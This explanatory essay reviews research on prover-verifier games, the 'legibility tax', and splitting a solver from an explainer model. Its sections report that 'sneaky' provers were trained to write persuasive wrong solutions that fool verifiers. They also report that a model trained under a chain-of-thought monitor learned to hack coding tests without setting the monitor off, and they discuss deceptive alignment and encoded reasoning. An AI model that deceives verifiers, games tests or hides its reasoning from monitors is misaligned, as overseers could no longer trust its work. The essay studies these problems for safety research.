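# Separating the model that solves a problem from the model that explains the solution

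## Why training one model to be both correct and checkable cost accuracy

A language model usually writes out some working, called a chain of thought, before it answers a mathematics problem. Writing these steps helps the model get more problems right, and a reader can check them to decide whether to believe the answer. But the same text may not serve both purposes well.

A solver is a model rewarded in training only for correct answers. A verifier is a smaller model or a person that judges from the written solution whether the answer is correct. The writing matters because the verifier is weaker than the solver. A verifier that could not have solved a problem may still be able to check a solution if its steps are laid out clearly. A solution's legibility is how easily a reader of limited ability can tell whether it is correct. A legible solution need not record how the model actually found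 its answer.

In July 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained one model only to give correct answers, and another to give correct answers that a small verifier could easily check. The first model became very accurate but its answers were nearly unreadable, while the second model's answers stayed readable but were less accurate.

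### Training for correctness alone

The problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, to which the group added 100,000 synthetic examples from ChatGPT. The model was from the GPT-4 family and had gone through a light round of training on mathematics written by people. It wrote a solution, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made solutions with matching answers more likely, regardless of how they were worded.

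Accuracy rose strongly, but the solutions grew longer as the model began solving each question in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had grown so long that they hit the maximum length.

To measure the damage, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to mark each solution as correct or incorrect. The contractors could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and they got no feedback on their judgments. The researchers told them to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. In one sample task, the solution garbles a premise, saying that a pink frog "is a green toad", but gives the correct total weight of 260 pounds. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and worked for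 at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 data points and excluded four contractors who seemed to be guessing.

The contractors could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from 3,000 steps into the training, and more so on those from 7,000 steps. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where a reader most needs to be able to check the solution.

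The human figures cover only problems of middling difficulty for the model, because the contractors judged only problems on which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions. This rule excluded about a third of the problems in each round.

### The prover–verifier game

The remedy goes back to Cem Anil and colleagues, who proposed the prover–verifier game in 2021 and tried it on small classification tasks. A prover writes solutions, a verifier scores them, and each trains against the other. The aim is checkability, the formal counterpart of legibility, which has two parts. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to a problem $x$. Let $c$ equal 1 if the final answer of a solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $v$ be the verifier's score for the solution, between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues then define:

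- Completeness: for every problem $x$, $c(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ and $v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$. The prover is always right, and the verifier always accepts.
- Soundness: for every prover $\pi'$ of the same model family and every $x$, if $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ then $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$. No such prover can get a wrong answer accepted, however persuasively it writes.

Since $c$ depends only on the final answer, a solution with a false step and a lucky result counts as correct.

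The first definition makes perfect accuracy part of checkability. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) call this unnatural, because a model can fail on some problems and still write perfectly checkable solutions to the others. Their version of completeness requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions. I think this narrower definition is more useful for studying how checkability affects accuracy, because it separates the two.

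Neither people nor neural networks meet either standard perfectly, so the experiment's goals were approximate: a prover that is usually right, and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's right answers and rarely accepts a wrong one under a limited set of attacks. Training repeated the same steps in each round.

1. The researchers sample solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, balanced between right and wrong. A small verifier learns from pairs of these solutions to score the right one above the wrong one.
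2. The prover then trains on a separate half of the problems. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
3. In the main run the round stops once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

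The verifier is trained on the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. OpenAI's published sample solutions to a problem about ages show this change. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky solution from round 1 is correct until the last step, where it gives five times nine as 36. The one from round 3 makes its error earlier, using 5 instead of 3 as Aliya's age. Its calculations from there are correct, and it concludes that the father is 75.

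The rewards need some care. In theory any reward will do that meets two conditions: a solution whose correctness suits the role always earns more than one whose correctness does not, and among suitable solutions the more convincing earns more. In practice the group got its best results from a rule that bends the first condition. Let $V'$ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the batch. Then

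$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the correctness suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a helpful prover gets −1 for a correct but slightly unconvincing solution, but only −0.2 for a wrong solution with $V' = 0.2$. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness ahead of correctness because training converged better that way.

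They also prove that, in an idealized version of the game, making solutions checkable does not reduce accuracy. The verifier moves first, on the assumption that the prover will make its best reply (a setup whose stable point is called a Stackelberg equilibrium). If any wrong solution could earn a positive score, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier's error would rise, so no such solution exists at equilibrium. The helpful prover then does best by always being correct. But the proof assumes a prover that can represent every possible mapping from problems to solutions, and real training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium. The loss of accuracy arises somewhere in these differences between the idealized game and real training.

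### What the game kept and what it gave up

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more correctly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and substantially more accurate. But OpenAI says its accuracy improved half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone.

From a chart in the original paper, Kim and Lee read the gap as about 60% accuracy against 80%. Combined with OpenAI's "half", these figures would put the starting model near 40%, but that is an estimate from rounded numbers, and nobody reports it as a measurement.

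The verifiers also became harder to fool. To test this, the group trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute, the size used in the main run, remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

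The evidence on persuasive wrong answers is weaker for people. The paper's abstract reports that human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell as training went on, which would mean that tricks developed against a small model also work on humans. That result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. The main study of 75 contractors used the helpful prover's solutions, so the wrong ones contained that prover's own mistakes rather than deliberately misleading errors. The main study supports the claim that the game makes honest attempts easier to judge, but it is much weaker evidence for soundness with a human verifier.

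### Why the loss became a "tax"

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the difference in accuracy between a model trained for legibility and one trained for correctness alone. They cite a blog post by Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, for the term, although the phrase does not appear in the post. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) discusses more generally the burdens of making an AI system do what its developers intend, and separates lost performance from development expense and delay before release. The legibility tax is a performance tax, which exists when the unaligned model scores $Z$ on some capability and the aligned one scores $Z' < Z$.

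Leike preferred to express such a tax in computation. If the aligned model must always make two attempts and keep the better one to reach $Z$, the tax is 100%. The OpenAI experiment measured its tax in accuracy, so it doesn't show how much extra computation would recover the lost accuracy. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that a tenfold or hundredfold cost could be acceptable in some circumstances for AI systems that do alignment research.

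### Where the accuracy may have gone

The helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with two prompts. Within a round, the helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose and then fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may be responsible, because training that makes wrong answers more likely under the sneaky prompt can also make them more likely under the helpful one. Training a helpful prover with its own weights would test this directly.

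Their more general explanation is that the prover's chain of thought was also the solution that the verifier read, so pressure to make it convincing may have limited its use for thinking. They conclude that their measurement may be too pessimistic, and suggest that a second model could write the justification. Kim and Lee similarly suggest that the prover may have lost accuracy because it had no room to reason before it began the proof.

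The size of the legibility tax also depends on the baseline. An earlier checkpoint of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate and more legible, so the accuracy gap would have been smaller. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they know of no principled way to decide when to stop training to preserve legibility.

The reward also seems likely to have reduced accuracy, because it can punish a correct solution more heavily than a wrong one. The researchers defend it only as an aid to convergence. They tried a rule that put correctness first, but training went badly. The two roles settled into recognizably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to tell the styles apart instead of finding errors. They ran no human evaluation of that version, so we don't know whether it would have lost less accuracy for the same legibility.

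Verifier size made little difference when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. A verifier as large as the prover led to strong accuracy but poor legibility, and it did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers say poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures. But at least the second looks like the original trade-off between accuracy and legibility, because a strong verifier puts little pressure on the prover to write for a weak reader.

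No one has tested any of these explanations separately from the others. The experiment shows that this procedure reduced accuracy on one easy dataset with known answers, but other ways of getting checkable solutions might not.

### What later work has repeated

The finding that training for correctness alone can make a model's text harder to read has held up fairly well elsewhere. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and a fixed output format, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that its chains of thought were hard to read and tended to mix English and Chinese. For the successor model, also called DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance on coding and left it about level on mathematics. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants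 rated DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought the least interpretable of four kinds of text, though ratings are a more subjective measure than timed judgments of correctness.

A closer test on GSM8K, reported in Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), gave mixed results. They trained two versions of each of three small models, one by rewarding correct answers and the other by having it imitate written solutions. Other small models then read increasingly long portions of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained versions wrote solutions that were harder to follow, even when the two versions were matched as closely as possible for accuracy. For Qwen, there was practically no difference. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had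 to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to discover new behavior. But OpenAI's prover also started out with fair skill at such problems and its text still degraded, so prior skill is probably not the full explanation.

In the same paper, Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on a model's drift from human language also limits the reward it can reach, which seems to make the tax unavoidable. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the chain of thought. A model that wrote ordinary prose and then gave the right answer with ever greater certainty would count as drifting without limit, because the human reference distribution always leaves some probability on wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller reply that correct answers after human-like but mistaken reasoning would show that the words had changed their meaning. That may be so on problems people cannot solve,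 but it does not show that a correct solution to a grade-school problem has to be hard to read. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

Only one study has partly replicated the loss of accuracy. In Kim and Lee's modified version of the game, which used small open models, the prover reached 22.3% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for a solver trained only to be correct. They did no human study. Other researchers have extended the theory or measured legibility differently. For example, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) generalizes the game to further protocols, while *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a text as legible if a weaker model can successfully continue it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still cites the 2024 experiment for the finding that training against a small verifier helps human readers, and none of the later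 studies named here had people judge solutions from such a game.

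## Two arguments for giving the explanation to a second model

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using two models but did not try it. The first model, the solver, would work out the answer in whatever text worked best. The second, the explainer, would turn that chain of thought, or scratchpad, into something a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues call the explainer a "translation model", and Kim and Lee call it a "translator".

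The first argument for having a second model write the explanation is that the solver could stay as accurate as training for correctness alone can make it. The second is that a model rewarded for written reasoning that looks good may learn to keep its real aims out of that reasoning.

### The accuracy argument

Written out in steps, the argument about accuracy runs as follows.

1. The legibility tax arises because a single text has to serve both for solving the problem and for convincing the verifier.
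2. The text that a model uses to solve a problem need not be the text that the verifier reads.
3. A second model can rewrite the solver's text in a form that the verifier can check.
4. It can do so without changing the answer.

So the verifier gets a solution it can check, and the system stays as accurate as the solver.

Kirchner and colleagues claim only that a prover may be able to become legible "at less or no cost" to accuracy. Kim and Lee later built an explainer, and their experiment is relevant to premises 3 and 4.

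If nobody retrains the solver and the explainer always repeats its answer, the system gives the solver's answers and so cannot be less accurate than the solver, whatever caused the tax in 2024. Premise 4 establishes this without premise 1. Premise 1 gives the reason for wanting a second model. If the tax came mainly from sharing weights with the sneaky prover, for example, it would be simpler to give the sneaky prover its own weights.

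Premise 3 can fail without affecting the accuracy figures. An explainer could repeat every right answer and still write explanations that the verifier rejects. The tax would then reduce the share of right answers that a weak reader can confirm, instead of the solver's accuracy. Premise 4 also creates a problem, because an explainer that keeps the solver's answers keeps the wrong ones too. The system then depends on the verifier to reject a well-written explanation for a wrong answer.

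### Evidence on whether one text can do both jobs

*DeepSeek-R1* contains the nearest thing to a direct test of premise 1. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the R1 family with and without its language-consistency reward. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward also caused the small drop in coding performance already mentioned. So pressure on the text reduced performance, but apparently much less than in the OpenAI experiment. However, keeping to one language is a light demand, and a chain of thought in flawless English can still be too hard for a small verifier to follow.

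*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a model could think in any language, including code, and have the result translated for the user. The scores it quotes don't isolate how readable reasoning affects accuracy. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero appears to beat the finished R1, 86.7% to 79.8%, but the higher score comes from majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts. Without voting, R1-Zero scored 71.0%. The finished R1 also had training that R1-Zero lacked, which could affect either comparison.

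Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues came at the question through training data. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* they fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about events that coincide in time. The training examples all ended in right answers, but the reasoning before the answer came in several kinds:

- raw reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1
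- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after reading the traces
- correct derivations that an algorithm built from the relevant facts.

The raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the algorithm's derivations did worse than the summaries and explanations. But when a hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, read five examples each, they found the derivations easier to follow than the raw traces. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, they rated the derivations 4.84 out of 5 and the raw traces 3.46. They also found the raw traces far more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the derivations.

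This supports a weak form of premise 1, that the text a model learns most from need not be the text people find clearest. But the small models learned from another model's writing, and the researchers never pushed a model to write more clearly and measured what it lost. Length may also explain part of the result, since R1's traces are verbose and may contain more to learn from.

The same study mildly supports premise 3. GPT-4o-mini was not specially trained to explain, yet its summaries scored 4.54 and its explanations 4.28 on the question about following each step. However, the raters did not have to find errors, and text that is pleasant to read can still be hard to check. The prompt for the explanations also told GPT-4o-mini that it had answered correctly, which nobody could guarantee in real use. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that chains of thought should serve only to improve performance,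 and that researchers should develop explanations for users separately.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, compared 12 finished open models using 84,396 of their traces on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. The researchers showed a much weaker model the opening of a trace, let it finish the problem, and repeated this with progressively longer openings. A trace scored well if the weaker model was often right across all these lengths.

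More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the weak model less. The correlation was −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.37 after adjusting for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, ranked eleventh of the twelve models for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the four most accurate at 70% each, ranked first and third. An accurate model can evidently write text that a weaker one can use, although these two models' traces were long and repetitive, which would make them tiring for a person to read.

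Models from different companies differ in many ways besides accuracy, so this correlation does not show that making one of them more legible would make it less accurate. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists only because developers have not trained for both.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, posted on a forum for AI safety research, also gives a positive reason to expect the two uses of a text to agree, based on how language models compute. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so on a long problem it has to carry intermediate results forward in the words it writes. Replacing those words with a row of dots normally removes the benefit of writing them. Human language is a good medium for reasoning aloud, and models are already fluent in it. On this view, a model that can reason will already produce a readable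 chain of thought.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Training for accuracy alone does not reliably produce text that a weak reader can use, and pressure for readability has reduced accuracy substantially in some set-ups but only slightly in others. This makes separation worth trying, but it does not show that a single text cannot serve both purposes.

### Could one model write both texts?

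One objection is that the solver could explain its own solution, by thinking freely in a scratchpad and then writing a clean proof for the verifier. Kim and Lee, who suspected a lack of room to reason, list this experiment as future work. Kirchner and colleagues are also undecided. They suggest separating the chain of thought from the proof when they discuss their results, but mention a second model only in their limitations and future work.

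The objection is easier to judge once we distinguish three kinds of separation. Separate texts means the verifier never scores the scratchpad. Separate weights means different networks write the scratchpad and the explanation. Separate training means rewards for the explanation never change the solver.

| Arrangement | Does the solver have a scratchpad that the verifier never scores? | Can training on explanations change the solver? |
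|---|---|---|
| One model, one text (the 2024 game) | No | Yes |
| One model, scratchpad and then proof | Yes | Yes |
| Two models trained on a joint reward | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed solver, trained explainer | Yes | No |

If the tax has the cause given in premise 1, separate texts should remove most of it, and one model can produce both. But using one model doesn't guarantee that its solving accuracy won't fall. Reinforcement learning normally makes everything in a successful output more likely, including the scratchpad, even if the verifier received only the proof. Developers can exclude the scratchpad from the update, but the update still changes weights that the model uses for solving. Its accuracy might fall, stay level or rise, and developers can only find out by measuring it.

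Separate weights do not solve this on their own. If a developer trains two models together and rewards both when the verifier accepts the explanation, the solver will come to favor solutions that are easy to explain. That could be good, but it brings back the pressure the second model was meant to remove.

Separate training also doesn't require two wholly different networks. Kim and Lee's solver and explainer both started from the same Llama model, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights for each, so the two could share nearly all their weights and still be trained independently. A distinct second model is a convenient way to meet the accuracy argument's two requirements, which are separate texts to address the suspected cause and separate training to guarantee that the solver keeps its accuracy.

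No one has yet compared a fixed solver and a trained explainer with a single model that writes a scratchpad and then a proof, keeping other conditions equal. Until someone does, we can't say how much of any accuracy preserved comes from the second model and how much from the room to think before writing the proof.

### The inspectability argument

Kirchner and colleagues' other reason is to preserve what developers can learn by reading the chain of thought. They warn that any training pressure on the chain may worsen deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers wish while hiding different aims. If the reward depends on how the chain looks, a model that reveals a plan to cheat loses reward. It can avoid that loss by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text. Requiring a separate explanation to be presentable, instead of the chain, would remove the incentive to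 leave things out.

There is some evidence for the danger. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, by reading the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, could catch it exploiting flaws in coding tasks, and that adding such a monitor to the training reward helped while the pressure was light. But a model trained under the monitor also learned to cheat without setting it off, as participants note in the forum discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. In one example, most of the chain seems to be an honest attempt to diagnose a bug, but a few words near the end allow for changing the test to match the program's behavior. One participant relays a caution that this cheat is so simple that the model may not need to reason about it, so its absence from the chain doesn't prove concealment.

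*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise says that direct pressure on the chain of thought may cause encoded reasoning, in which the words carry information that a monitor can't understand. Even *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which defends reading chains of thought, accepts that they will mislead if training pushes hard enough against revealing the reasoning.

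Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, designed Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser to address this worry. The Shoggoth does the reasoning. Its name, taken from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is a nickname for the raw language model behind a polite chatbot. The Face is a separate model that reads the reasoning and writes the reply users see. The Paraphraser rewords the reasoning to remove any message hidden in the exact choice of words. Developers train the Face to give replies that people like, but they never reward the Shoggoth's chain of thought for looking good.

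An explainer is supposed to help a verifier catch errors, whereas the Face only has to produce replies that earn approval, and it may learn to censor or mislead. The design allows this because a developer could compare the polished reply with the candid reasoning behind it.

In *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* and related comments, Abram Demski calls the idea great "as a science experiment" but doubts that it makes sense as a safety method for deployed systems. He compares the untrained chain to a canary in a coal mine. The chain can warn developers of deception, but training against what it reveals would make it unreliable as a warning. Developers would therefore have to discard the model, and he expects companies with money at stake to find excuses for keeping it. He also thinks deception is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so he would rather keep models away from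 it throughout training.

Demski has another objection, which applies to any joint reward. If the Shoggoth is trained together with a deceptive Face, its chain of thought may stay candid, but it learns to produce thoughts that help the Face deceive. A fixed solver would avoid this problem because it would not be updated on the explainer's success. Demski also points out that the Paraphraser has to know many ways of expressing the same meaning and must not be open to manipulation by the text it rewords. He holds at least some of these views with very low confidence.

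OpenAI adopted part of this separation when it released its o1 models in 2024. It hid their chains of thought and showed users a model-generated summary. It gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the chain for signs such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that monitoring required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the chain to follow its policies or please users. It also did not want to show users a chain without that training. Yet the same announcement described integrating OpenAI's safety policies into the chain of thought as an effective way to teach the model human values, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the chain unaltered.

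Developers can also train against the chain of thought by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while it trained Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A second model would not prevent this kind of mistake, because a faulty training program can just as easily send a solver's scratchpad to the wrong grader.

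Like the guarantee of accuracy, inspectability depends on training the explanation in a way that does not affect the solver, but it also requires a scratchpad that people can read. An explainer might make good use of a scratchpad that is gibberish to people, in which case the accuracy argument would still hold but the inspectability argument would fail. This is a concern because the model in OpenAI's own 2024 experiment produced unreadable solutions even though no one had pressed it to hide anything.

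### What a second model costs

The explainer takes up memory, unless it shares most of its weights with the solver. It also adds delay, because it has to process the problem and the whole scratchpad before it can start writing. Scratchpad length varies widely between models. In the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716.

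Two models of equal size need no more than twice the computation of one model writing both texts. A system could reach that limit by running both models at every step and keeping only the word from the model whose turn it is to write. A better-organized system would use less computation, and a smaller explainer would reduce it further, provided it could follow the solver's work. A new solver may also write differently enough that developers have to retrain the explainer.

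In the terms of Jan Leike's 2022 post on alignment taxes, the proposal replaces a loss of performance with extra computation and development work. A doubling of computation is well below the tenfold increase he could accept in some circumstances.

Users may also lose useful information if the explanation replaces the scratchpad on their screens. A participant in *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* describes a task at which o3-mini kept failing for no visible reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its chain of thought, which let the user work out that the task needed more written reasoning than o3-mini was producing. Developers could show users both texts, because showing a scratchpad to users does not by itself put training pressure on it, but they would have to keep users' reactions to the scratchpad out of the solver's reward.

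## The decoupled prover–verifier game and what its experiment showed

So far, one published experiment has kept a solver fixed, trained an explainer for it and measured the effect on accuracy. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, released the paper in February 2026 and revised it in June. They report that their system answered 56.9% of test problems correctly, almost the same as the 57.0% that its solver reached alone.

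These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the explainer receives the solver's final answer in its prompt and only has to copy it. The verifier may also have been able to solve many of the problems without reading an explanation.

### The players

Kim and Lee first train the solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. For each problem, the solver writes a scratchpad, which two explainers receive. The faithful explainer rewrites it for the verifier and must end with the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The sneaky explainer must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and can either follow the scratchpad or invent a flawed solution. The verifier sees the problem and one explanation, and scores how likely the answer is to be right.

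Of the two explainers, only the sneaky one sees the true answer, because a weak model without it might accidentally give the right answer while trying to be wrong. Knowing the answer also makes the sneaky explainer a better-informed attacker than OpenAI's sneaky prover.

"Faithful" here means only that the two final answers agree. An explanation can be faithful in this sense and still take different steps from the scratchpad.

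The verifier's utility has the same form as in the original game. Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the faithful and sneaky explanations of a problem $x$. The verifier's score $v$ and the correctness $c$ are as before. Then

$$U_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(v(x,f(x)),\,c(x,f(x))\big)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(v(x,g(x)),\,c(x,g(x))\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is zero only when the score equals the correctness. So the verifier does best by giving 1 to every explanation with a right answer and 0 to every explanation with a wrong one.

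An explainer's utility depends first on whether it kept to its role. The faithful explainer gets less utility if its explanation changes the solver's answer, and the sneaky explainer gets less if its explanation ends in the right answer. Beyond that, the faithful explainer gets more utility when the verifier accepts right answers, and the sneaky explainer gets more when the verifier accepts wrong ones. The solver is responsible for getting the answer right, whereas in OpenAI's game the helpful prover was.

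### The theorem

As in the original game, the verifier moves first and the explainers make their best replies. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of this game correspond to explainers that are faithful and checkable. At equilibrium, the faithful explainer always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts its explanation whenever that answer is right and rejects every text with a wrong answer.

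1. Imagine a verifier that gives 1 to every text with a right final answer and 0 to every other text. It makes no errors, whatever the explainers write. Since the verifier moves first and could choose this rule, its error at any equilibrium must also be zero.
2. Every text with a wrong answer must then score 0, for the same reason as in OpenAI's proof: the sneaky explainer would exploit any that scored higher. That is soundness.
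3. The faithful explainer loses by changing the solver's answer, so it keeps it.
4. On a problem that the solver got right, the faithful explanation therefore has a right answer. If the verifier scored it below 1, that would again be an error. So the verifier accepts it, which is completeness in Kim and Lee's narrower sense.

The converse is easier to prove. If an arrangement has these properties, no player can gain by changing strategy, because the verifier has no errors left to remove, the faithful explainer already gets the top score for every right answer, and the sneaky explainer gets 0 whatever it writes.

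The argument does not depend on the solver's accuracy. OpenAI's theorem was about a prover that is always right, but this one holds whether the solver is right 57% of the time or 5%.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the explanations help a reader who can't solve the problem. The verifier imagined in step 1 never uses the explanation. It has the right answer and compares it with the last line, so the right number alone would score as well as a careful proof, and completeness and soundness would both still hold. The explanations' usefulness to that reader has to come from the verifier being weak, but the proof puts no limit on the verifier's ability.

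The verifier's training labels still depend only on whether the final answer is correct, so the verifier also learns to accept explanations with false or missing steps if they end in the right number.

### The reward used in training

In practice Kim and Lee adapt the reward from OpenAI's game. The explainer writes four texts for each prompt. The verifier gives each a raw score, and the program normalizes the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result $V'$. A faithful explanation that keeps the solver's answer then earns

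$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solver's answer is right} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solver's answer is wrong} \\ -2 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

An explanation that breaks its role by changing the answer also gets −2. So training, unlike the theory, penalizes changing the answer no more than keeping it and being less convincing than average.

Suppose the four texts have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3.

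| Raw score | Normalized score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.07 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | −1.60 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver was right, the most convincing text gets the highest reward, as it should. When the solver was wrong, the explainer should learn to make the error easy to see, but the least convincing text gets the lowest reward. The two above-average texts both get more, and the less convincing of the two gets more than the other.

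The learning method, RLOO, compares each text's reward with the average reward of the other three. When the answer is wrong, the first text's reward is 0.44 above the average of the others, the second's is 1.16 above, and each of the last two is 0.80 below. Training therefore makes the two more convincing texts more likely, even though both argue for a wrong answer.

This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. With four texts, a score normalized in this way cannot exceed √3, about 1.73, so a convincing explanation of a wrong answer always earns at least −1.73, which is more than −2. OpenAI's rule had a penalty of −1 and did not divide by the standard deviation, so a very convincing wrong solution could earn less than an unconvincing one, which is impossible in Kim and Lee's version.

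The faithful explainer isn't given the true answer either, so it can treat wrong scratchpads differently only if it can recognize them. When it can't, it has to write as if the solver were right, and the verifier has to detect the error without much help from the text.

### The experiment

The solver and both explainers started from Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B, a newer and smaller model from Alibaba. The problems came from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K, the grade-school collection that OpenAI used. The makers of GSM8K-Aug repeatedly showed GPT-4 five random training problems from GSM8K and asked for five new ones, according to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). After filtering, they had about 379,000 problems.

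Kim and Lee trained the solver by reinforcement learning for eight passes over its data, with a program checking its final answers. They then ran eight rounds of the game. In each round, they first trained the verifier for four passes over explanations labelled right or wrong, then trained the explainers against it for up to eight passes.

A round ended early if the sneaky explainer's average verifier score overtook the faithful explainer's. Kim and Lee compared the scores only on problems the solver got right, because on the others both explainers would be defending a wrong answer. They averaged the scores over many training steps so that one lucky batch could not end a round.

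The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

| System | Right final answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |
| Trained solver alone | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with faithful explainer | 56.9% |

The explanations ended in the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

### Why the answers agreed

The faithful explainer's prompt contains the problem, the whole scratchpad, and an instruction to "use the exact same reasoning and answer as the scratchpad". The explainer is also told to end with an answer line, which the program has already filled in with the solver's final answer. A model that can follow simple instructions will copy that line. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the explainer understood the solution or that its steps lead to the answer.

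The accuracy result follows arithmetically from agreement this high. If the explainer changes the answer on 0.2% of problems, the system's accuracy can't differ from the solver's by more than 0.2 percentage points. Assuming one text for each of the 1,024 problems, the solver's 57.0% is 584 right answers, the system's 56.9% is 583, and 99.8% agreement means the explainer changed two answers. One change must have turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the other must have replaced one wrong answer with another.

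So the 56.9% is not independent evidence that writing explanations doesn't reduce accuracy. It also means the explainer wrote explanations with wrong answers for 441 problems, about 43% of the test, and the verifier would have to reject all of them.

These points don't make the accuracy claim false. The design guarantees, as intended, that the explainer keeps the solver's answer. Giving the explainer that answer is a good engineering choice for a user who wants the solver's answers, but it may affect the quality of the explanation.

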